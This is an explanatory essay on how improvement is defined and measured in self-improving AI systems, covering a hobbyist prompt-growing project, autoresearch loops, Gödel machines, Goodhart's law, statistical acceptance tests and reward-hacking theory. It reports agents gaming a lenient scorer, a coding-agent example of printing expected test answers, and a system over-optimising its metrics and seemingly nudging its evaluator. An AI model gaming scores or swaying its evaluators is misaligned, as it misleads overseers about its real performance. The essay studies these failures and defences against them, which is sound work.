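# Defining and measuring improvement in self-improving AI systems

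## Self-improving systems and the question of what counts as better

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, or of the process that produces its successor, and keeps the changes that look better. Those parts may be the instructions a language model receives, the notes it saves between runs, the program code around it or its numerical weights. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design machines more capable than themselves (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Working systems stayed narrow until language models could write and run code. Research has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, although its search favoured recent work.

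Every self-improving system needs a way to tell changes that make it better from changes that make it worse. A hobby project from around the start of 2025 illustrates the difficulty and is small enough to understand in full.

ollie_ (2025), a hobbyist posting on the forum LessWrong on 4 January, described the project in *How i’m building my ai system, how it’s going so far*. A program assembles a long prompt about itself and sends it to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. It turns the reply into actions and carries them out on itself, and the results show up in the prompt for the next run. The prompt holds a record of the previous run, the contents of files, messages from a Telegram chat, performance metrics over time, a description of an "emotional state" and a file that the system may edit freely. It contains no order to improve. ollie_ wanted to see whether improvement would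 come without one, so the prompt in essence describes the system and asks what it would like to do.

The prompt started at between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens (word pieces) and had grown to about 15,000, or 26 pages in a word processor, after 260 runs. When a commenter asked what the project was for, ollie_ answered that "better" and "improving" are very hard to define, and that the rough measure for now was growth of the input "whilst maintaining clarity of thought".

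That measure has some merit. ollie_ had found that a long prompt with many distinct sections and no overall direction breaks down far below the 200,000 tokens that providers advertise, so getting to 15,000 took work: summaries of old data, new section headings, and memories stored in two formats at once. But the post reports no task that the system could do at 15,000 tokens but not at 5,000. Whether growth and clarity can serve as checks on each other depends on who judges the clarity, and here that seems to have been ollie_, reading the logs.

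ollie_ writes that before the prompt had a section for predictions, the system became "overly concerned with its performance metrics as a proxy for improvement" and began over-optimising. ollie_ also had to intervene during the runs to keep it from becoming incoherent. The post says the system improved itself "with nudging", which is fair, but the nudging makes it impossible to separate what the program contributed from what its builder did.

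One of the oldest programs of this kind had the same dependence. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues note that its success leaned heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the rules that led nowhere. (They take the point from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is also one of the survey's authors.)

### Propose, evaluate, keep or drop

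Most current systems run a stricter loop than ollie_'s. Autoresearch, a small project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is about the plainest. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* gives the steps:

1. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, edits the file that trains a small language model.
2. The training runs for exactly five minutes.
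3. A script computes one number, validation bits per byte: how many bits the newly trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text kept aside for checking. Lower is better.
4. If the number fell, the edit stays. If not, the file goes back to what it was.
5. The next edit starts from the surviving version.

At this rate, the loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night. The agent that proposes the edits doesn't change overnight, so one may doubt that this is *self*-improvement. *Rehearse* (2026), a paper on such loops, counts it as self-improvement because the agent improves the code it will run next.

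Evaluation takes the most resources, so designers look for ways to do less of it. *Rehearse* adds a stage in which a judge model (a language model used for scoring) ranks the candidate edits, and only the top one goes on to training. The paper also describes a hazard it calls the confidence cliff, in which a loop's choice of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate.

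*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) puts the general process in symbols, following Ren and colleagues. A system is a pair, A = (θ, Σ). Here θ stands for the weights of the language model and Σ for the scaffold, the program around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. One round of self-improvement is then

Aₜ₊₁ = IMPROVE(A₀, …, Aₜ; Sₜ)

where Sₜ is whatever information the update draws on, such as task results, logs of earlier runs or written criticism. Despite the name of the function, nothing in the formula guarantees that version t+1 is better than version t. There is a term for the evidence and no term for the quality that the evidence is meant to track.

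### What a system can change

The easiest parts of a system to change are its prompt and its stored memory, which holds the notes and skills it saves in one run and reads in later ones. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a research agent that can rewrite its own prompts, tools and skills, as well as a "playbook" of lessons from past runs. Other systems rewrite the scaffold's code. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* keeps the language model fixed and treats everything around it as a source-code repository that can be revised in each generation.

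Changing the weights requires training. In on-policy self-distillation, a method that Chen and colleagues date to 2026, a model first attempts a problem unaided. The same model, now given a reference solution, assigns probabilities to each token of the attempt, and training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards these. The widest loop includes a whole company. Anthropic reports that as of May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, some of which is used to build later versions of Claude. Chen and colleagues cite this figure but use Anthropic's account to frame their survey, not as evidence.

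Ren and colleagues describe changes to the weights as slower and more lasting than changes to the scaffold, which are easier to undo. This difference also affects measurement. Anyone can compare an old and a new prompt on the same tasks in an afternoon, but a company cannot repeat a year without its AI tools to see what difference they made.

### Target, proxy and evaluator

The *target* is the quality one cares about, such as real capability over a range of tasks. Nobody can measure it directly, so people measure a *proxy* in its place. The *evaluator* is the test suite, person or model that produces the score used to decide which changes to keep.

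In autoresearch, the target is presumably a training recipe that yields good language models. The proxy is bits per byte after five minutes of training, and the evaluator is a fixed script. An edit that speeds up learning in the first five minutes would count as an improvement even if it hurt a five-day run. In ollie_'s project, the token count was half of the proxy, and ollie_ was the evaluator.

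Chen and colleagues define a self-improving system as one that takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines what "better" means. They argue that including the evaluator matters because they trace every failure they catalogue back to it. One can check whether a system meets this definition, but if the evaluator is poor enough, a system can meet it in every round while getting worse at everything its users care about.

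One protection is a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. Ganesan's system, the Infinity Machine, meets this condition in some cases but not others. It does so on research problems that have hidden data, where its agents see only a public score and the system picks the winning solution by that score. Ganesan then reports the solution's score on private data that no agent saw. On a route-planning task, for example, the private score rose from 0.58 for the starting solution to 0.88 for the winning one.

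Changes to the system itself follow a different rule. A program tests each candidate on two sets of tasks, "held-in" and "held-out", and accepts the change if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the running cost is at most one and a half times that of the current version. Because the held-out scores help decide which changes are kept, that set is no longer strictly held out after enough of these decisions. The rule also doesn't require a gain, so a change that has no effect or causes a slight loss can pass. If each comparison is only with the previous version, ten losses of 0.02 would add up to 0.2 without any of them being rejected. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review, presumably because a gain that large is more likely to be an error or a trick than a real improvement.

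Ganesan reports that the system tried only once to adopt a playbook of its own through this procedure, and the guard rejected it on cost. Good output from a self-improving system is weak evidence that the system improved itself. Ganesan claims four advances on open problems in quantum information, but acknowledges that the operator's hand-made changes to the scaffold were decisive for several of the results.

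*Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding agent that must pass a set of tests might write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected answers. Ganesan reports four cases in which agents gamed a lenient scorer, usually within a single iteration. That is a small count from one author's account of his own system, over six days and fourteen problems, but it shows that these agents usually needed little search to find the scorer's weakness.

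This general pattern is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the number people aim at, which is a proxy in the sense used above. If a dealer pays its staff by the number of cars they sell, they will sell more cars, some of them at a loss. The staff have not cheated and the sales figures are correct, but the figures no longer track what the dealer wanted. Goodhart's law therefore covers more than reward hacking. It is a rule of thumb, and formal results on proxies are needed to determine when the damage is large and when it is tolerable.

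### When the measured system can reach the measure

Like a car dealer's sales staff, a self-improving system adapts to the measure used to judge it. Unlike the staff, it improves entirely through this adaptation. Each round discards what scored badly and builds on what scored well, so if a quirk of the evaluator favours an edit, its effect carries into every later version. Selection alone can cause this, without any intention to deceive.

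Sometimes the system can also read its own scores. ollie_'s program included its performance metrics in the prompt, and the model's replies soon discussed them at length. One memory, stored on 30 December 2024, described stable metrics and rising token use as a sign of "effective cognitive architecture scaling". Because the prompt included the seven latest memories in full, this note praising a growing prompt took up space in the next one. ollie_ also had the impression that some of the output subtly encouraged another run, though this was visible only across many logs. One person's impression proves little, but any such encouragement would have reached the person evaluating the system.

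The obvious defence is to prevent the system from changing its evaluator. In autoresearch, the agent may edit the training file but not the evaluation code. Ganesan divides the whole system in the same way. The agents may propose changes to the prompts, tools and memory, but they cannot write to the scorers, the private data or the acceptance rule. Nearly all of the work in Chen and colleagues' survey likewise improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. They reserve the term "open-ended self-improvement" for systems that also modify the criteria of improvement, and they see the main safety concerns in those systems.

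However, somebody has to write a fixed evaluator for every new problem. In its autonomous mode, the Infinity Machine gives this job to an agent too, which picks an open research problem and writes the program that scores the solutions. Ganesan adds three checks. The scoring program must give the right verdict on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third agent that has not seen the program re-examines the winning solution. In three runs, each of which matched the best published result, the checks helped, and one of them ruled out a task that relied on an outdated record. In one run, however, the agent's score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

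## What "improvement" can mean

Whether a score is misleading depends on what counts as improvement, and researchers have meant at least five different things by "better". A new version of a system may be better than the last because it has a higher expected utility, earns reward faster, scores higher over a stated range of tasks, learns new skills from less experience, or produces better successors. A change that improves a system in one of these senses can make it worse in another.

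### Expected utility

The strictest definition is that of Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is a theoretical design, and nobody has built a full one. A utility function settles what "useful" means, and a typical choice is the total reward still to come:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

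Here s is the machine's present state, including its code, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at time t is r(t), and T is the time when the machine's life ends. E is the expected value, an average over the ways the environment might respond, weighted by probability.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment, the rewards and u itself. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has a proof that

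u(rewrite now) > u(carry on without this rewrite)

A machine that carries on also keeps searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for every better rewrite that the search might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine never accepts a rewrite when waiting for another would have had higher expected utility. He also gives a relaxed version, which requires only a proof that the rewrite does no harm. Even that is stricter than the acceptance rule in Ganesan's Infinity Machine, which allows small measured losses.

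This strictness means the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine may never be able to make some good rewrites. It would probably run out of time and memory long before that limit mattered. A coding agent also works for people, and nobody has axioms that describe how they will respond to its output.

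A system can also increase its utility without becoming more capable. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that rewards repeating one simple action endlessly, as fast as possible. For this task, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, and this is an improvement as measured by its utility function.

### Reward per unit of time

Six years earlier, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, had used a test that needs no proofs. Their learner has a single life, which never restarts, and some of its actions change its own policy, the rules by which it picks actions. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂, …, vₖ be the times of the changes still in force. The *success-story criterion* is

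R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < … < (R(t) − R(vₖ))/(t − vₖ)

Each fraction is an average rate of reward from some moment until now. The leftmost covers the learner's whole life, and the others start at successive changes. The rates must rise from left to right, so the learner must have earned reward faster since each change than between the previous surviving change and that one.

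Suppose a learner has earned 300 units of reward in 100 hours. It had 60 when it made its first change, at hour 40, and 210 when it made its second, at hour 80. It has averaged 3 units an hour since the start, 4 since the first change and 4.5 since the second, so the algorithm keeps both changes. Had it earned only 70 units in the last 20 hours, those rates would be 2.8, about 3.7 and 3.5. The algorithm would then undo the second change, because the rate since that change is lower than the rate since the first, and keep the first.

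Time spent learning counts against the learner, because that time is still included in the measurement. A change also gets credit for reward that arrives after later changes, including those it made possible. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that the method, combined with a search through programs, greatly shortened the search on a series of increasingly complex mazes.

The weak point is that each change happens only once. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm generalises from a single experience, the reward per unit of time since the change. If the tasks happen to get easier after hour 80, a useless change made at hour 80 will pass. A learner can also satisfy the criterion by never changing anything. Finally, the learner's own policy has some influence over when its changes are evaluated. Schmidhuber (1997) gives a sensible reason for this in *A Computer Scientist's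 View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, which is that rewards may arrive late, so the learner must be able to delay evaluation.

### Task scores, learning and successors

Most current research uses a third definition, which compares versions on tasks. Ren and colleagues write the capability of version t as

mₜ = E[ Φ(x, τ) ], subject to bₜ ≤ B

where x is a task drawn at random from a held-out collection, τ is the record of what version t does with it, and Φ is the evaluator. The resources used so far are bₜ, and B is the most that the run may use. Ren and colleagues want researchers to report mₜ for every round, since a run can stall or go backwards and a single peak score would hide this.

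This definition needs no axioms, and anyone can give the old and new versions the same tasks. However, the result depends on which tasks are in the collection. If 70% of them are coding problems, coding has 70% of the weight, even if nobody intended that. The average, mₜ, also stays the same when a new version starts solving ten tasks and stops solving ten others. Ren and colleagues therefore also ask how often a new version fails tasks that an earlier one solved.

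The AI researcher François Chollet objects to treating skill as intelligence at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The definition also takes account of how far a task demands more than its practice examples teach, which Chollet calls *generalization difficulty*:

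GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H(a) is the length of the shortest program that produces a, and H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a given b as input. The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples, and the "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the real test. GD is zero if the training solution already passes the test, and close to one if it doesn't help at all.

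A system can gain skill by storing answers without becoming a better learner, and Chollet's definition distinguishes the two. The definition is harder to apply to a system that has already changed itself fifty times. Version 50 may pick up a new task quickly because it inherited notes on similar tasks. Chollet would count those notes as prior knowledge and correct for them, but nobody can compute the correction exactly, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for arbitrary data. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

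The remaining sense, producing better successors, is the one behind Good's intelligence explosion. A version can perform tasks only moderately well and still have excellent descendants, a quality that researchers call metaproductivity. This sense depends on another definition of improvement to specify what makes a successor better. A task score doesn't account for descendants, whereas a Gödel machine's proof covers the rewrites that follow, and the success-story criterion credits a change with the reward that later changes bring.

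A change can be an improvement in some of the five senses but not in others. Suppose a coding agent saves worked answers to 500 common problems. Its score rises on any test with similar problems, and it earns reward faster for as long as users keep asking about such problems. It learns a new programming language no faster than before. If the saved answers fill up the prompt of every later version, its successors may be worse. Whether its expected utility goes up depends on which problems it will face and how long it will be in use.

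### Three versions of one system

Even someone who settles on task scores has a choice left to make. Suppose a system has produced three versions. Version A solves 60% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks. Version B solves 80% and 45%, and version C solves 55% and 70%. The overall score depends on how much weight coding gets:

| Weight on coding | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 69.5 | 59.5 | B |
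| 50% | 60 | 62.5 | 62.5 | B and C |
| 30% | 60 | 55.5 | 65.5 | C |

If coding has 70% of the weight, B is a clear improvement on A, but at 30% a system that kept B would have become worse. B is better than A when coding has more than three-sevenths of the weight, about 43%, and C is better than A when coding has less than two-thirds.

A does not rank first under any weighting. But a user who cares most about avoiding a bad result might judge each version by its weaker skill, and then A ranks first with 60, against 55 for C and 45 for B. Schmidhuber likewise allows a utility function to reward the worst case instead of the average. So the ranking depends on how the scores are combined as well as on the weights.

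Cost can also change which version is better. Suppose A and C cost $0.10 per task, B costs $0.40, and coding still has 70% of the weight. On a hundred tasks, B solves 9.5 more than A and costs $30 more, or about $3.16 for each extra task solved. B is the better version if a solved task is worth $10 to the user, but A is better if it is worth only $1. The test results alone can't settle which is better because they don't include what a solved task is worth to the user.

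### The argument against a single metric

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. Capability has several dimensions.
2. Changes to a system can trade one dimension off against another.
3. No weighting of the dimensions is neutral.
4. So a single number can rank versions only with the help of a choice that the measurements themselves do not supply.

There is evidence for the first two premises even within a single task. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which nine language models revised their own literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in adequacy, meaning how faithfully the translation conveys the original, were smaller and less consistent. These dimensions improved at different rates, which is not enough to show a trade-off. Trade-offs do seem likely wherever a resource is fixed, such as prompt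 length or a training budget. But many changes make nothing else worse. For example, repairing a broken tool can help with every task. The second premise therefore holds only for some changes, which is enough for the argument.

The result of weighting categories equally depends on how someone has divided up the tasks, so equal weights don't avoid the third premise. With coding and writing as two categories, B and C tie. If the test's designer splits coding into Python, JavaScript and databases and leaves writing whole, coding gets 75% of the weight and B wins by 71.25 to 58.75 (assuming that each version does equally well in all three). If the designer splits writing into three instead, C wins by 66.25 to 53.75, though neither system has changed. Chollet accepts that his own measure needs a function that assigns a value to skill at each task, which he calls the measure's "subjective frame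 of reference".

Measuring improvement also requires deciding how to weight earlier and later rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, compares two agents in a single environment. One quickly starts earning a reward of 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads from then on, so which agent is better depends on how many steps are counted.

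A fixed utility function ranks every version of a system, however many dimensions are involved. Using one is the right approach for a builder with a definite purpose. A company that sells a coding tool, for example, has good reason to weight coding heavily. But whoever wrote the function chose its weights. The ranking also orders versions by how well they serve that purpose, and the best of them may not be the most capable, as the machine that deletes its own software illustrates.

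The function that scores each version must also stay fixed. If each version's score comes from its own function, a version can "improve" by adopting a goal that is easier to reach. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents whose actions can select the utility function for the next step, and notes that this may change how the agent evaluates its future actions. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one.

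Legg and Hutter offer a more ambitious reply, a single number meant to cover every environment. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal measure of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. They justify giving simpler environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

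The measure gives one number, and its main strength is breadth. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas the computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Systems with that kind of flexibility score higher on their measure. But Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the value but never finish. They say this makes a practical test hard to build.

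The weights also depend on the reference machine, the computer on which K measures the length of programs. Changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very long programs, but a couple of bits can decide a comparison between two versions. Suppose there are only two environments, coding and writing. If coding takes two bits fewer to describe, it gets four times the weight, and B beats C by 73 to 58. On a machine whose language makes writing two bits shorter than coding, C beats B by 67 to 52. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's focus on performance across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the principle behind the weights.

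A more practical reply is that language models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so one underlying factor may be enough to describe them. Composite capability indices rely on this. *Universal Intelligence* discusses a similar idea about people, that intelligence is a general ability affecting many kinds of performance and can be estimated by measuring many of them. The reply seems strong for comparing models from different years, because larger training runs improve many skills at once and a single number then loses little information.

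The case for combining skills into a single index is weaker for successive versions of one system. Height and weight are correlated across adults, but a man who gains ten kilos does not get taller. Similarly, much of the correlation between skills across models probably comes from differences in the models' size and training, and these don't change when a system edits only its scaffold. Researchers can measure the relevant correlation, the one across versions of the same system, by testing every version on every skill. An index based on the average would rate B and C equal at 62.5, although they are 25 points apart on each skill.

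### When a version is better on every weighting

If a new version scores at least as high as the old one on every dimension, it is at least as good however the dimensions are weighted. If it also scores higher on at least one, economists call it a *Pareto improvement*, and it is better under any weighting that gives every dimension some weight. If it scores lower on any dimension, it is worse under a weighting that counts only that dimension.

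A version D that solves 65% of coding tasks and 62% of writing tasks, at the same cost as A, is a Pareto improvement on A. D is not a Pareto improvement on B, which is better at coding, or on C, which is better at writing. None of A, B and C is a Pareto improvement on another, so a system that accepted only Pareto improvements would never move from A to B or C, even for a user who only wants code.

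The guarantee covers only the measured dimensions. It also needs enough tasks per skill. With 100 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so D's lead over A could easily be luck. The guarantee gets harder to meet as dimensions are added, because a loss on any one violates it.

People can often agree on a range of weights without agreeing on an exact number. If cost doesn't matter, B beats both A and C whenever coding gets more than half the weight. A firm that is sure it needs code more than prose can therefore choose B without deciding how much more.

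## Why a measure fails once changes are selected by it

A firm that has decided how much coding matters to it still has to measure how well each version codes. Under Goodhart's law, that measure may stop tracking coding ability once a system uses it to select changes, but the law doesn't explain why. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this failure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them in more detail.

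### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true ability plus random error, a version with a very high score probably has both high ability and a positive error, so its ability is predictably lower than its score. For this reason, a system that tries a hundred edits of its prompt on a small test and keeps the highest-scoring one will overrate that edit.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy and the target are correlated over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, a system might repeatedly rewrite a sorting program and time each version on lists of 1,000 items. Ordinary programs that are fast on short lists tend to be fast on long ones. But after thousands of edits, the fastest version may be so specialized for lists of 1,000 items that it is slow on lists of a million.

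*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. For example, versions of a coding agent that write more tests may also write better code, because careful versions do both. If the agent then instructs itself to write twice as many tests, its code may not improve. Garrabrant points out that merely choosing between algorithms by their test results can't cause this, since the choice doesn't affect how an algorithm performs. The risk arises when the agent that proposes edits can predict what will raise the score and designs its edits to do that.

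*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one form, the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In a self-improvement loop, a model rewarded for every accepted edit has the same kind of incentive as the breeders. The agents that gamed a lenient scorer in Ganesan's Infinity Machine are a likely example.

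*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about noise. The point about noise is a good one. Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four, because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Timing the sorting program on more lists of 1,000 items reduces the noise, but it won't reveal that the program is slow on lists of a million.

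### The best of a hundred equal versions

Noise alone can produce apparent progress. Suppose a system makes 100 variants of itself, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. The standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the system will record a best score of about 62.5%, a gain of 12.5 points, even though that variant is no better than the others.

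Usually some variants really are better than others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the ability to expect behind a score, when both ability and noise follow normal distributions and the noise averages zero:

expected ability = mean + (score − mean) × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(noise))

With the noise held at 5 points, the best of 100 variants comes out as follows:

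| Spread of true ability (standard deviation) | Score of the best variant | Its expected true ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 points | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 5 points | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| 10 points | 78.0% | 72.4% |

When edits differ a lot in their effect, most of the measured gain is real. Late in a run, the large gains are probably gone and the remaining edits make little difference, so most of the measured gain is luck.

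Testing the winner on new tasks removes the upward bias in its score. If all the variants truly solve 50%, the winner's expected score on 100 new tasks is 50%, because its luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. The new score still has a standard error of 5 points. Garrabrant describes the general method, which is to optimise with one proxy and estimate the true value with a second whose errors are independent of the first's.

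The false improvement recurs and grows if the system keeps using the same tasks. Suppose each version always gives the same answer to a given task, and each edit affects 20 of the 100 tasks at random, giving each a 50% chance of success. The system makes 100 edited copies of its previous winner, which scored 62.5%, and keeps the best, which scores about 67%. The third round brings the score to about 71% and the fourth to about 74%. Each new winner keeps most of the previous winner's lucky answers, and selection adds more. Every version still solves 50% of new tasks. The same effect can inflate scores on the "held-out" tasks in Ganesan's acceptance rule.

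Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often this kind of selection fails. In their experiments, agents revised their own scaffolds for question answering, reading comprehension and programming, while the language model stayed fixed. When the system accepted any candidate that beat the current version on a fixed validation set, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

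### Requiring evidence for each change

The usual response is to accept a change only when a statistical test supports it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with such a test. The system may search for promising candidates by any method. It then freezes one candidate, sets the test's error level, compares the candidate with the current version on freshly sampled tasks, and installs it only if the evidence meets that level.

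The error levels come out of a budget δ for the whole run. One way to divide it is

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

where αₖ is the highest chance that test number k may have of passing a candidate that is no better than the current version. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. However many tests follow, the levels never add up to more than 5%. The chance that the run *ever* accepts a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 5%, provided that each test keeps to its level given everything that happened before it. If the definition of utility also stays fixed, then with at least 95% probability the true utility never falls. It may never rise either, since a system that rejects everything also satisfies the theorem.

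The price is a large amount of testing. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired comparisons that is enough for a simple version of the test:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here μ is the true gain and β is the chance of missing it. The formula gives about 8,100 comparisons at the first test and 13,100 at the tenth for an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 5 points. A 1-point gain requires 25 times as many. More powerful tests can use fewer comparisons, but small gains still require many.

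In a 2026 revision of the work, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of a system that tunes a method of numerical integration. When the system accepted every candidate that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none did. The budget raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7% but required 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test of each candidate, with no budget for the run as a whole, also made no errors and reached 77.7%, and it used fewer evaluations than the error budget.

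A second set of simulations, with noisier effects, shows the missed gains. Here the budget did reduce errors: at most 0.2% of runs accepted a change that wasn't an improvement, against 3.4% to 4% with plain 5% tests. Yet the runs with the budget ended with lower utility in all four settings, because they rejected useful changes in order to avoid errors that were nearly all changes with no effect. One modest but real gain had a 29% chance of being accepted at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the level the budget allows for the tenth test. A lifetime budget therefore seems worth using mainly where one bad change would be hard to undo. For edits to a prompt, a plain test of each candidate may well be enough.

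Zihe Gao and colleagues set a less demanding requirement by limiting the expected *share* of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. Under this rule, each accepted change lets the system test later changes less strictly. The share of accepted changes that were not improvements fell from 45.59% to 2.78%, and the average final gain was 24.84 points, the highest among the acceptance rules they compared. Their system reuses validation tasks, so the guarantee assumes that the resulting bias stays below a limit the user sets. It is unclear how a user would know in advance what limit to set.

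These tests deal with noise, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, budgeting for errors cannot fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated data or an evaluator that has changed. For example, a sorting program tuned to lists of 1,000 items would pass these tests with overwhelming evidence.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can be simpler than its target without ever ranking a worse option above a better one. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

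Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen changes the total by at most 1. This can turn a one-room lead on the proxy into a tie in true value, but not into a loss. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together.

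This works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the two-room proxy can score a worse policy higher. For example, a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. A policy that cleans only the attic, nine times out of ten, has a true value and a proxy value of 0.9.

The main theorem generalises this. It applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The set of policies must contain an *open* set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Then any unhackable pair of reward functions, neither of which gives every policy the same value, ranks all the policies in the set identically. A safe proxy on such a set is therefore either useless, because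 it gives every policy the same value, or already ranks every policy as the target does.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two such sums don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only good policies doesn't prevent this, because the set of all policies within some margin of the best also contains an open set.

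The theorem doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) all lie on one line. It also proves a counterpart of the main theorem for systems that plan in an imperfect simulation of their environment, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets.

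Any self-improvement run compares a finite number of versions, so some safe proxy for those versions will normally exist. This doesn't help a builder much, because the builder must choose the proxy before the versions exist and can't check it without knowing how they truly rank.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues say. A single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if optimisation would never find it or the difference is tiny. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that scores best on it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. A builder wants to know whether maximising the score would leave the system worse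 than it started, and this definition comes close to capturing that when the seed system is the reference.

### True reward under increasing pressure

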